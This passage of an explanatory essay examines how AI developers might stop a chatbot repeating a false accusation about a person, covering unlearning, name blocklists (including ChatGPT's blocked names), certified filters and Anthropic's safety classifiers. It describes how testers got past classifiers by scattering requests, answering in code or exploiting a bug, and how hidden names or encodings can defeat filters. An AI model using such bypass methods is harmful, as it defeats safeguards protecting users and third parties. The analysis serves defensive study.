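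RULE is good evidence that developers can greatly reduce the probability of a known statement, but it still falls short of what Marta Quill needs. At 0.1% per question, the accusation would appear in 18% of months with 200 questions each. If every question had carried the same 0.1% risk, about 12% of them would have leaked within 128 answers, rather than the 4.1% that did. The remaining leaks were therefore probably concentrated on a few questions, and hers could be one of them. RULE also trains the model on the same questions used in the benchmark, so the result is weaker evidence about questions worded differently.

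A developer can reduce leaks further with a setting called *top-p*, which limits the model to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability reaches p. At a top-p of 0.2, the number of leaks on TOFU hardly rose with more tries, even at a high temperature. In the example with "teacher" at 67% and "convicted" at 9%, that setting would leave only "teacher". Like zero temperature, it gives no protection where "convicted" is the most likely word.

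Unlearning can also go too far. Reisizadeh and colleagues used NPO, an unlearning method, to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and it seemed to work perfectly. But when they added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer" to a multiple-choice test, the model chose it more than 90% of the time. When they asked the model to answer in its own words, it wrote gibberish.

After unlearning, a model may still be able to infer a fact it no longer states directly, so *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests questions that combine several facts. For example, a model that has stopped answering "Was Marta Quill convicted?" might still include her in a list of local teachers with criminal records. By contrast, *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) describes its form of forgetting as "almost irreversible". It uses three other models to reword test questions, which makes it harder for a method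 to pass by suppressing a single wording.

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that passing a forgetting benchmark is not evidence that the information can't be recovered another way. Looking inside the model can't yet confirm this either. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) introduces a way to measure how accessible knowledge remains after unlearning, but a company removing one statement would need reliable predictions for individual facts, and the method's were hardly better than chance.

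### Removing the data and keeping the statement out

The retrained model in the TOFU test had never seen the facts about the authors, yet it produced 62% of them at least once in 128 tries. Some were presumably lucky guesses, since a question about an author's field has a limited number of plausible answers. In another test, Reisizadeh and colleagues asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland. A model retrained without the news story answered correctly, with 669, at least once in 64 tries.

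Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this should be expected. They distinguish two aims that people often confuse: *removal*, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the weights, and *suppression*, which keeps particular content out of the answers. A developer can achieve either one without the other.

The surest way to remove data is to delete it and train a new model from scratch, which is extremely expensive for a large model. Even then, the new model can reproduce deleted information by combining what it learned from the remaining data. For example, a model that knows what phone numbers look like may generate a number that was deleted from its training data. Bogen and colleagues also describe an image generator that was trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse but could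 still draw a recognisable Mickey, because its training data included people's own photographs, such as those from Disney World.

Users can also supply information that the retrained model lacks. If a user gives it a few details about a person, the model may correctly guess something about that person's health, based on similar people in the data. Similarly, a user who mentions that Marta Quill handled the money for a pensioners' club may prompt a story about embezzlement that appeared on no web page.

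To stop the false story about Marta Quill, the company could delete every page that mentions her from the training data, but the story may come from thousands of pages about people who did commit fraud. Deleting those too would leave the model with much less information about fraud, so it would answer many legitimate questions badly. The mathematics of unlearning doesn't determine how much data the company should delete.

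Suppression directly limits what a model outputs, either by changing the model, as most unlearning methods for chatbots do, or by adding filters around it. Bogen and colleagues think suppression can make a statement less likely but can't guarantee that it will never appear. The information also stays in the weights, which may matter if a law requires the company to delete someone's data.

Bogen and colleagues still see some use in unlearning. Retraining without the facts reduced the leaks in the TOFU test, and a court may accept an imperfect method. In 2019, the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of search results in Europe without necessarily deleting the underlying information. Bogen and colleagues expect that judges would assess suppression in AI models by whether the company made a reasonable effort, which is close to what Volokh proposed for libel.

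Removing training data could even backfire for Marta Quill. Deleting a false web page should help if that page is the source of the accusation. But if the model made the story up because its training data contained so little about her, deleting the few accurate pages would leave even less. The next person to ask what she was convicted of would then avoid a false answer only if the model replied that it had no information.

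## Blocking exact words and names

Changing or instructing the model can make the accusation against Marta Quill less likely, but no method so far has reduced its probability to zero. A list of forbidden words can reduce the probability to zero for the exact words on the list. Software can stop the model from writing a listed string, or it can search the finished answer for one. Neither method depends on what the user typed.

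### How to forbid a string

The simplest ban during generation is a logit bias against a single token, but a company that used one to block the name Marta Quill would have to suppress "Quill" everywhere, including in answers about quill pens or porcupines. A ban on a sequence is narrower because it sets the score of "Quill" to minus infinity only when the text generated so far ends in "Marta". The token's probability is then exactly zero, because exp(−∞) is 0.

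The model could still write "Qu" and then "ill", so a more careful method compares characters instead of tokens. Before the model picks each token, the software adds each candidate to the text so far and discards any that would complete the banned string. The finished answer provably can't contain the string, because the answer starts empty and no added token can complete it. This holds for any question and any model weights.

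With a blocklist, the model writes its answer without restriction, and a filter then searches the answer for each listed string and replaces the answer if it finds one. This search is also exact, and a deployer can run it without access to the token scores.

Searching the finished answer for a name is probably safer than banning the name during generation. A ban makes the model continue with a different word, so the answer may accuse somebody else, as in "Marta Quinn was convicted of fraud".

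Both methods block only the listed string. "MARTA QUILL", "Marta Quill" with two spaces and "Marta Quill" with a Cyrillic "a" each count as a different string. Engineers can catch many such variants by converting text to lower case, removing extra spaces and replacing lookalike letters before comparing it with the list. "Ms Quill" still needs its own entry, and a description such as "the teacher who robbed the pensioners" won't match a list of names.

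The company also has to decide whether to list the accusation or the name. Listing the accusation misses reworded versions of it. Listing her name stops every version that names her, but it also stops every true statement that names her. In the earlier example, 60 of the 200 monthly answers about her contain the accusation. If all 200 use her name, the block stops those 60 and the 140 acceptable answers. OpenAI has blocked the names of real people in this way.

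### The names that stopped ChatGPT

Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, is a former chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. In early 2023, members of the public told him that ChatGPT was describing him as one of the criminals. He told The Courier, an Australian newspaper, that the answers included a 30-month jail sentence for him, and that their other paragraphs could be entirely correct. In late March, his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct the false claims, according to *ChatGPT falsely accused a mayor of bribery* (Prakash, 2023).

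Accounts of what happened next differ. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) reported that OpenAI resolved the case in April 2023 by agreeing to filter out the false statements. Willison (2024), linking to that article, wrote that Hood had settled out of court. Hood told The Courier that OpenAI first ignored the letter, then sent an aggressive reply that relied on a small disclaimer on its website. Later, he said, it corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error message when people asked about him. He dropped the case because of the cost and because the changes had reduced the damages he could expect. Hood was directly involved, so his account is the better evidence of why there was no lawsuit.

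About a month after Hood threatened to sue, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT failed on his name, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*. This got little attention until late November 2024, when users found that ChatGPT couldn't say "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024) described how it would start to answer a question about him, then erase everything and show the message "I'm unable to produce a response". Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same effect, according to 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'*. Rewording the question didn't help if the answer had to contain the name.

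Users soon found five other names that stopped ChatGPT, including Hood's. OpenAI has explained very little about most of them:

| Name | Who he is | What OpenAI has said | What reporters inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Nothing specific | His threat to sue |
| Jonathan Turley | American law professor | Nothing specific | ChatGPT's invented sexual harassment scandal about him |
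| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | A spot check found made-up claims about him | No clear reason |
| Guido Scorza | Italian privacy regulator | Nothing specific | His request to have his data deleted |
| David Faber | American news anchor | Nothing specific | Perhaps a privacy request |
| David Mayer | A name many people share | A tool flagged it by mistake | A theatre historian, or a member of the Rothschild family |

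An OpenAI spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people to protect their privacy (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024). Zittrain reported a fuller explanation from OpenAI in The Atlantic in December 2024, in an article later reprinted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025). OpenAI told him that it blocked a tiny number of names, either because of privacy requests or because the model kept making things up about someone. He traced the blocks to a patch from early 2023 that had hardly changed since. OpenAI said that something more refined was on its to-do list.

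Two weeks earlier, Ars Technica had inferred that the blocks probably resulted from complaints about made-up claims. Techdirt called this speculation, and the Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that OpenAI had never disputed it. Zittrain's article supports the reporter's account of the filter's purpose, but it also shows that a complaint wasn't necessary, because Zittrain had never made one. Suing OpenAI didn't guarantee a block either, since Mark Walters was suing the company for defamation when Ars Technica tested his name, and it did not stop ChatGPT.

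Zittrain's experience suggests that the filter was separate from the model. ChatGPT could write his name if it included his middle initial, or discuss him if the user told it to write "banana" instead. Otherwise, the answer stopped just before his name or a couple of syllables into it. Ars Technica also found that the blocks had no effect on OpenAI's API. Adding Marta Quill to the list would therefore have hidden the accusation from ChatGPT users, but not from users of a chatbot that a shop had built on the same model through the API.

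### Who pays for a blocked name

A filter on the name "David Mayer" affects everyone who has that name. Ars Technica pointed out that a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. The theatre historian David Mayer had suffered from a similar mistake for years, because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used his name as an alias. The New York Times reported that the historian had trouble with travel, payments and letters until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case was connected to the block.

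Anyone who knows a blocked name can also use it to disrupt other people's chats. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint type on a picture of an equation. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user might not have known why. A website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from reading it.

The person a block protects may not want it. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) asked whether people should have a right to be known as well as a right to be forgotten. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. For a mayor or a professor, disappearing from a popular source of information may be a serious loss. Marta Quill might mind less, but she would probably still prefer a chatbot that says she is a teacher.

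Techdirt thought name blocks might be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats but doubted that they could scale. Each name added to the list also blocks correct answers, and common names block the most. Computing power isn't the obstacle, since standard software can search a text for a million names almost as fast as for six.

OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" in early December 2024 and left the others in place. In April 2025, MRC Free Speech America (2025), an advocacy group, asked ChatGPT about Turley several times and still got only the error message. That test is now more than a year and a half old, so it doesn't show whether the block still exists.

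### The birth date OpenAI could not block by itself

In April 2024 noyb, a European privacy group, filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Noyb's founder, Max Schrems, told Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people demand that companies correct false information about them. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date. Verdict's *ChatGPT hit with GDPR complaint* reported that, by noyb's account, OpenAI offered to block all of his personal details but could not remove only the date.

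A program can easily ban one date, but a model that is guessing may give a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Fifty plausible birth years contain about 18,000 dates, and people write dates in many formats. Nearly all of those dates also appear in harmless answers, and a date is false only when the answer gives it as Schrems's birthday.

The company could narrow the rule by blocking dates only in answers that name Schrems, but this would still block answers about the legal campaigns he is known for, which would contain many dates. To block only the wrong birthday, the filter would have to detect that a sentence states when he was born, which requires interpreting its meaning. With only a word list, a company has little choice but to block far more than the false statement, much as OpenAI reportedly offered to do.

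The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who filed his own GDPR complaint, describes a similar offer. He had asked OpenAI what data it held about him and how it had got them. He writes that OpenAI at one point tried to comply by blocking the generation of data about him, which he considered an obvious misunderstanding. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, argued that a system that can't produce accurate results about people should not produce data about them.

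### A limit that holds for every prompt

A word list protects only against strings that somebody has thought to write down. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, found a way to limit the probability of answers that nobody has listed. They call their basic guarantee an *atomic certificate*. For a particular answer y, it is a number ε(y) for which:

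P(y | x) ≤ ε(y) for every prompt x

P(y | x) is the probability that the system gives exactly the answer y to the prompt x. Testing can't establish that a claim holds for every prompt, because "every prompt" includes rewordings, long chats and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The method, called VALID, is meant for products with a narrow purpose, such as the shop's chatbot. A large, capable model L writes the answers, and a much smaller *guide model* G, trained only on text about the permitted subject, checks them without seeing the user's prompt.

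L first writes a candidate answer y, which is N tokens long. The software calculates L(y | x), the probability that L gives to this answer after the prompt, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text. It shows the answer to the user only if:

log₂ [L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN

The company chooses k. At k = 2, the answer can be up to four times as probable per token under L as under the guide, on average. If the candidate fails, L writes another, up to a total of T tries. If they all fail, the system replies "Abstained". For the whole system, M, Emde and colleagues prove that:

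M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

The proof considers two cases. If a prompt makes L's probability for y higher than 2^(kN) · G(y), the software rejects y before the user sees it. Otherwise, y can pass, but the chance of L writing it on any one try is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Over T tries, the total chance is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). This limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so a user can't raise it by asking differently.

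This makes attacks harder. If a user types "Repeat after me" followed by a forbidden sentence, L becomes much more likely to write that sentence, so the software rejects it for being too likely. An attacker has to find a prompt that keeps the sentence improbable enough to pass, and then hope that L writes it anyway.

Suppose the shop uses VALID and someone tries to get the answer "She was convicted of fraud in 2015." The guide was trained only on text about deliveries and refunds, so it gives each token a probability of about 1 in 1,000. If the sentence is eight tokens long, G(y) is about 10⁻²⁴. With k = 2 and one try, the limit for this one sentence is 2¹⁶ × 10⁻²⁴, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁰. That is nearly a quadrillion (10¹⁵) times lower than the 1 in 20,000 that Marta Quill needed.

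Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare, computer science news and medical questions. They set k so that the software rejected 10% of acceptable answers. At that setting, at least 95% of the off-topic answers in each test had a limit below 10⁻¹⁰. For the medical questions, L was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the guide had 184 million.

Stricter limits lowered the medical model's score on a standard test because the software also rejected some correct answers. The model scored 73.4% without VALID, 66.7% when the researchers required a limit of 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic answer in their test set, and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. The researchers estimate that a service receiving ten requests a second would need a limit of about 10⁻⁹ to keep off-topic answers to one a year. At that limit, it would probably lose a large share of its correct answers.

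### Why the limit doesn't protect Marta Quill

An atomic certificate covers one complete answer, token for token. If the model adds "Yes" at the start or changes "convicted" to "found guilty", that is a different answer with its own limit. To limit the probability of the accusation in any form, the company would have to add up the limits for all its wordings. A longer answer with 20 places where the model could choose among four equally suitable words has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, versions. If each had a limit of 10⁻¹⁰, the total would be about 110, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues accept that the full sum is impractical. Their *domain certificate* instead sets one upper limit on the probability of any single forbidden answer, which they estimate from a sample of such answers.

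The calculation also depends on the accusation being off topic. In a chatbot that answers questions about people, the guide would have to be trained on biographies and news, which contain many sentences like "She was convicted of fraud in 2015." If it gives each of the eight tokens an average probability of 1 in 5, G(y) is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, and multiplying by 2¹⁶ gives a limit of 17%. With five tries, the limit would be 84%. The accusation may be much rarer in practice, but the certificate can't prove it.

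A lower k would tighten the limit, but it would also block true sentences of the same kind. The guide may give about the same probability to "She was cleared of fraud in 2015." Emde and colleagues acknowledge that it often can't distinguish "semantically opposite but similar sentences". VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject without ensuring that its statements are true.

Very short answers are another problem, because the guide doesn't take the question as input. In the paper's example, "Once a year" is an acceptable answer about filing a tax return but bad advice about showering. If someone asks "Was Marta Quill convicted of fraud?", the model can make the accusation by answering "Yes". The guide won't treat that word as a problem, and a filter that checks only the answer for her name will miss the accusation too.

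### Copied text

Exact matching works much better for song lyrics and other copyrighted text. Copyright generally protects the wording rather than the ideas, so it is usually harmless if a filter lets through a summary of a song.

One simple method compares short runs of words. If a rights holder supplies a 300-word lyric, the software stores all 291 runs of ten consecutive words and compares them with every ten-word run in an answer. A single match is enough to stop the answer. The company doesn't have to predict which verse a user will ask for or how they will ask for it.

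The filter's mistakes depend on how many consecutive words must match before it blocks an answer. If it requires ten and the model changes every tenth word of a lyric, the filter misses an answer containing 90% of the lyric. Requiring only five would catch that copy, but if the song contains "at the end of the day", the filter would also block any other answer that uses the phrase. A company can test different lengths on real songs and ordinary answers before choosing one. Such testing can't solve the problem for a false claim about a person, because no sequence of words reliably identifies the claim.

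VALID's limit also works better for copied text, and Emde and colleagues partly based the method on earlier research into copyright. If the guide was not trained on a song, it will give a long verse from it a tiny probability. For a verse of 50 tokens with an average probability of 1 in 50 per token, k = 2 and one try, the limit is (4/50)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁵. A slightly altered verse would have its own limit, usually also tiny.

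Some restrictions on creative work cover more than copied words. Moon (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that in July 2026 ChatGPT was refusing to imitate the writing of famous authors, living and dead. A filter that looks for copied passages would miss an imitation made entirely of new text.

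## Filters that judge the meaning of an answer

A classifier can catch rewordings of an accusation that a word list misses, because it learns from examples what kind of text to stop. But it doesn't give the company the certainty of a word list, because it produces only a score, which is sometimes wrong.

### Scores and thresholds

A typical classifier calculates a raw score z for a text and converts it into a probability with σ(z), the same function as in Rana's curve. A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 3 becomes 95%. The company chooses a threshold, and the software blocks every text that scores above it.

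Suppose a classifier scores the month's 200 answers about Marta Quill, 60 of which accuse her of fraud. "Marta Quill was never convicted of fraud" may score nearly as high as a real accusation, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. In this invented example, the company has three options:

| Threshold | Accusations blocked, out of 60 | Accusations missed | Acceptable answers blocked, out of 140 |
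|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 57 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 1 | 42 |

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, so the company needs a better classifier to reduce both. A claim that a filter catches 95% of bad answers therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. To compare two designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and then measured how well it resisted attacks.

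### How Anthropic's classifiers work

Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers mainly to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. Staff first write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content in ordinary language. For example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, but explaining how to purify restricted chemicals is not. A model without safety training then writes questions covering each category, with harmless and harmful answers. Other programs translate and reword these examples and add known tricks for getting around safeguards. Anthropic trains the classifiers on these examples and a large stock of harmless text. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

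The 2025 system had one classifier for the user's question and another for the answer. After each token, the answer classifier estimated whether the complete answer would be harmful, and the software stopped the answer if the estimate passed a set threshold. In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.

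In further testing, some attackers got past the classifiers by scattering a forbidden request through harmless-looking material, and others by having the model answer in code. The January 2026 version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, judges the answer together with the question. This roughly halved the rate of serious breaches, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000, but made the classifiers 50% more expensive to run.

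To lower the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a probe. For each token, it calculates:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations from all of the model's layers, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The software keeps a running average of the raw scores so that one odd token doesn't stop an answer. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

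The probe checks every conversation. If its score passes a threshold, the software sends the conversation to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Suppose the probe gives a suspicious answer a raw score of 1 and the second classifier gives it −2. The combined score is −0.35, or a probability of about 41%. A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computing, so Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low. The second classifier also helps because it and the probe tend to make different mistakes. They agree with each other less closely than two separate classifiers trained on the same examples did.

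### What the tests found

In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring conversations without blocking them. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, and it sent about 5.5% to the second classifier. It used about one-fortieth as much computing as the version that ran a full classifier on every question and answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

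Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for the earlier system. The 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper, where it was the increase in refusals after Anthropic added the classifiers. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the earlier design, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, so the improvement may be much smaller than it looks. For the invented chatbot that gives 3 billion answers a month, even 0.05% would be 1.5 million refusals.

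Anthropic also offered outside testers up to $35,000 to find a single method that would get the system to answer eight forbidden questions in detail. The testers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious breach, which Cunningham and colleagues define as a method that gets answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight.

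The result is impressive, but one breach is too few to measure the improvement precisely. At the earlier design's rate, the testers would have found 3.7 breaches on average in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues don't count an attack as a serious breach if it extracts only two dangerous answers. They argue that an amateur would need reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon. This reasoning doesn't apply to Marta Quill, because a single answer calling her a fraudster can damage her reputation.

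Software errors can defeat a good classifier too. During the 2025 tests, a bug in the surrounding code let some participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### Repairing a filter after a report

In June 2026, soon after releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had to respond to a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that weaker models could do the same and that the work was routine defence, but it trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that this classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

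Anthropic had the classifier ready about three weeks after the model's release. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block requests that are probably harmless but look somewhat like dangerous ones. It calls this zone a "safety margin", because an attacker who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material.

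For an accusation of fraud against Marta Quill, the safety margin would be sentences such as "Marta Quill was cleared of fraud" and "Marta Quill teaches a class on fraud prevention". Blocking them would make the filter more reliable but would also hide the sentences most likely to clear her name.

A company can sometimes restore access to much of what a wide margin blocks. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology questions then triggered the classifier about 85% less often. Users could get help with lab results and symptoms again, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted. The 85% figure measures only the reduction in blocking. Anthropic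 checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests, but stopping a known-bad statement requires a stronger guarantee.

When these classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the software passes it to a less capable model. This makes sense for biology, because the weaker model knows less that could help an attacker. It would be a poor solution for Marta Quill, because a weaker model may be at least as likely to make up a conviction.

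A filter that is good enough for one model may also be inadequate for the next. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). The pause had already delayed some launches. Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, attributes to work on security and alignment.

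The pause is strong evidence that Anthropic relies on these filters, since it gave up sales to improve them. It also means that Anthropic did not consider its classifiers ready, even though it had some of the best published results and had studied the dangers involved for years.

### Why a false claim is harder to recognise than a dangerous one

Instructions for purifying a restricted chemical are dangerous no matter who asks for them. Most of the evidence that an answer contains such instructions is in the conversation itself, which mentions particular substances, equipment and steps. A classifier can learn these features from thousands of examples and recognise them in new answers.

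"Marta Quill was convicted of fraud in 2015" has no such feature. If another teacher was convicted that year, a true sentence about him would differ only in the name. A classifier that reads only these sentences can't tell which is false unless it has learned the facts about both people, and then it is relying on the same kind of memory that failed in the chatbot.

Anthropic's training method has the same difficulty. A model can write harmful and harmless chemistry answers from a list of rules because the rules describe what the answers contain. If the rule were "block false accusations", the model writing the examples would need information about which accusations were false. It could invent people and label the accusations against them false, but the classifier might then learn only to block accusations against people with unfamiliar names. It would block true reports about little-known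 criminals and allow false ones about celebrities.

The company could instead choose a category that is visible in the text, such as "says that a named person committed a crime". A classifier could probably learn this well. But if the company blocked everything in the category, its chatbot couldn't discuss most court cases, much of history or current news. The classifier is more useful as a first check, like Anthropic's probe. It could pick out the few answers that accuse somebody and send them to a slower program that looks for evidence.

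### Checking an answer against its sources

A source checker gets the missing information from outside the answer. It usually splits the answer into separate claims, finds relevant passages for each one and asks a language model whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. For "Marta Quill, a teacher, was convicted of fraud in 2015", it might find a school website that supports the claim that she is a teacher, but nothing about a conviction.

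The company then has to decide what to do when the search finds no supporting source. It could block every unsupported accusation, which would have stopped the invented embezzlement story about Mark Walters if the checker had read the real lawsuit. This rule is sensible for a private person like Marta Quill, because a true conviction would usually leave a record and a false accusation does a lot of harm. It would also block some true accusations whose sources the search missed.

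A source checker tests whether an answer matches the documents it was given, so its approval doesn't prove that the answer is true. If a forum post calls Marta Quill a fraudster and the chatbot repeats it, the checker will approve the accusation. It may also approve an accusation based on a court report about a different Marta Quill. The checker's accuracy at matching answers to documents shows, at most, how useful it is when the documents are correct and about the right person.

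Giving a second model documents to read can also make its judgments less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five open models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, adds search results to the conversation before the model answers. The researchers took 6,795 harmful requests, found five Wikipedia passages for each and collected about 54,000 answers from eight chatbots. Each of the five models judged the same answer twice, once with only the user's request and once with the passages added.

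The passages were harmless and did not change the answer, so the verdict should have stayed the same. It flipped in 8.4% of cases on average, ranging from about 5% for the most stable judge to 15% for the least stable. The researchers labelled 150 of the flips by hand and found that 64% turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, while the rest corrected a mistake. If that sample is representative, the passages made about 5.4% of verdicts wrong and corrected about 3%, so overall accuracy fell by only about 2.4 percentage points, which greatly understates how often verdicts changed.

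A single passage caused nearly as many flips as ten. Irrelevant passages caused slightly fewer flips than relevant ones for four of the five judges, perhaps because they were easier to ignore. Making the judges reason longer, or warning them about the added text, helped only a little.

These were fairly small models judging harmfulness, a task in which the passages were a distraction. A source checker needs its passages, and the strongest current models may be less affected. But a company that tests its filter on short questions and then connects the chatbot to a search engine should test again with search results included, because the filter's input has changed.

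### A filter for one reported claim

Marta Quill's notice makes the task much easier. She has proved that she didn't commit fraud, so the company no longer has to find out. It can store the sentence "Marta Quill committed fraud" as false and have a model judge whether each new answer asserts it. This is Volokh's table of barred assertions, except that it compares meanings instead of words. The model has to understand that "served time for swindling pensioners" asserts the claim and "was never convicted" denies it, but it doesn't need to know anything about her life.

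Suppose the filter catches 95% of the accusations. The chatbot makes the accusation in 30% of answers about her, so the chance that any one answer contains it and gets through is 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the month's 200 answers gets through is:

1 − (1 − 0.015)²⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The filter would cut the average number of people who read that Marta Quill is a fraudster from 60 a month to three. The company still couldn't tell her that the accusation wouldn't appear again, even though most people would call the filter successful and Volokh might well consider it a reasonable precaution.

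A better filter helps, but more slowly than one might expect. If the filter catches 99% of accusations, about what Anthropic reports for the technique from Amazon, the monthly chance that at least one gets through is still 45%. If it catches 99.9%, the chance is about 6%. To bring the chance below 1%, the filter could miss only about one accusation in 6,000.

The company could combine the filter with training to make the accusation rarer than either could alone. If training first reduced it to 0.1% of answers, as RULE did with facts about invented authors, and the filter then caught 95% of the remaining accusations, the chance per answer would fall to 1 in 20,000. Marta Quill needs that rate for a monthly risk of about 1%.

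This calculation assumes that the two methods fail independently, and they may not. The accusations a model still makes after training may be the ones with unusual wording, which the filter is also more likely to miss. A single filter's misses can also cluster in time. In an extreme case, a filter might catch everything in 19 months out of 20 and nothing in the other, perhaps because a local rumour has given people a new way of asking. The chance of at least one accusation getting through in a given month would then be about 5% instead of 95%, but all 60 would get through in the month when the filter failed.

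A company may object that it can't do this for everyone who complains. Suppose 10,000 people each get a filter that runs on every answer and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, the share that Anthropic's system refuses. If the filters err independently, a harmless answer would pass all 10,000 less than 1% of the time (0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), so the chatbot would refuse almost everything. And if each filter added 1% to the cost of running the model, together they would cost 100 times as much as running the model.

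But each filter needs to run only when the person's name appears. Searching a conversation for 10,000 names is quick and takes little computing power. If each person comes up in 200 answers a month, the filters run 2 million times, on fewer than one in 1,500 of the chatbot's 3 billion answers. One general model can do all the checking if the software gives it the stored claim along with the answer, so the company doesn't have to train 10,000 classifiers. At the middle threshold in the earlier table, each person's filter would wrongly block seven answers a month, or 70,000 in total, which is about one in 43,000 of all the chatbot's answers.

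The name search would have to cover the user's question as well as the answer, and it would still miss accusations that describe her without naming her. But a common name would cause much less trouble than it did in OpenAI's blocklist. An answer about a different David Mayer would trigger an extra check and then usually appear as normal.

So cost is a weak reason for refusing to build such a filter. Developers have a stronger reason for refusing to guarantee the result, because the filter misses some of the answers it should catch.

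### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Some researchers have proved that no filter can be perfect. The proofs are correct, but each depends on assumptions that fit some known-bad statements much better than others.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science about properties of what programs do, such as being malicious. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has it. A filter therefore can't reliably identify all malicious code in a model's answers. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, but Glukhov and colleagues point out that detecting malicious software is still very hard in practice.

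Their own theorem covers answers of limited length. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user requests, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. It also treats a coded version of a forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. Under these assumptions, a consistent filter must permit either every text or none.

Suppose a filter permits "The shop opens at nine" but forbids "Marta Quill is a fraudster". A reversible code can swap those two sentences and leave all others unchanged. If the user knows that code, "The shop opens at nine" could be the encoded accusation, so the filter has to forbid it too. The same argument applies to every other permitted sentence, so the filter has to forbid them all.

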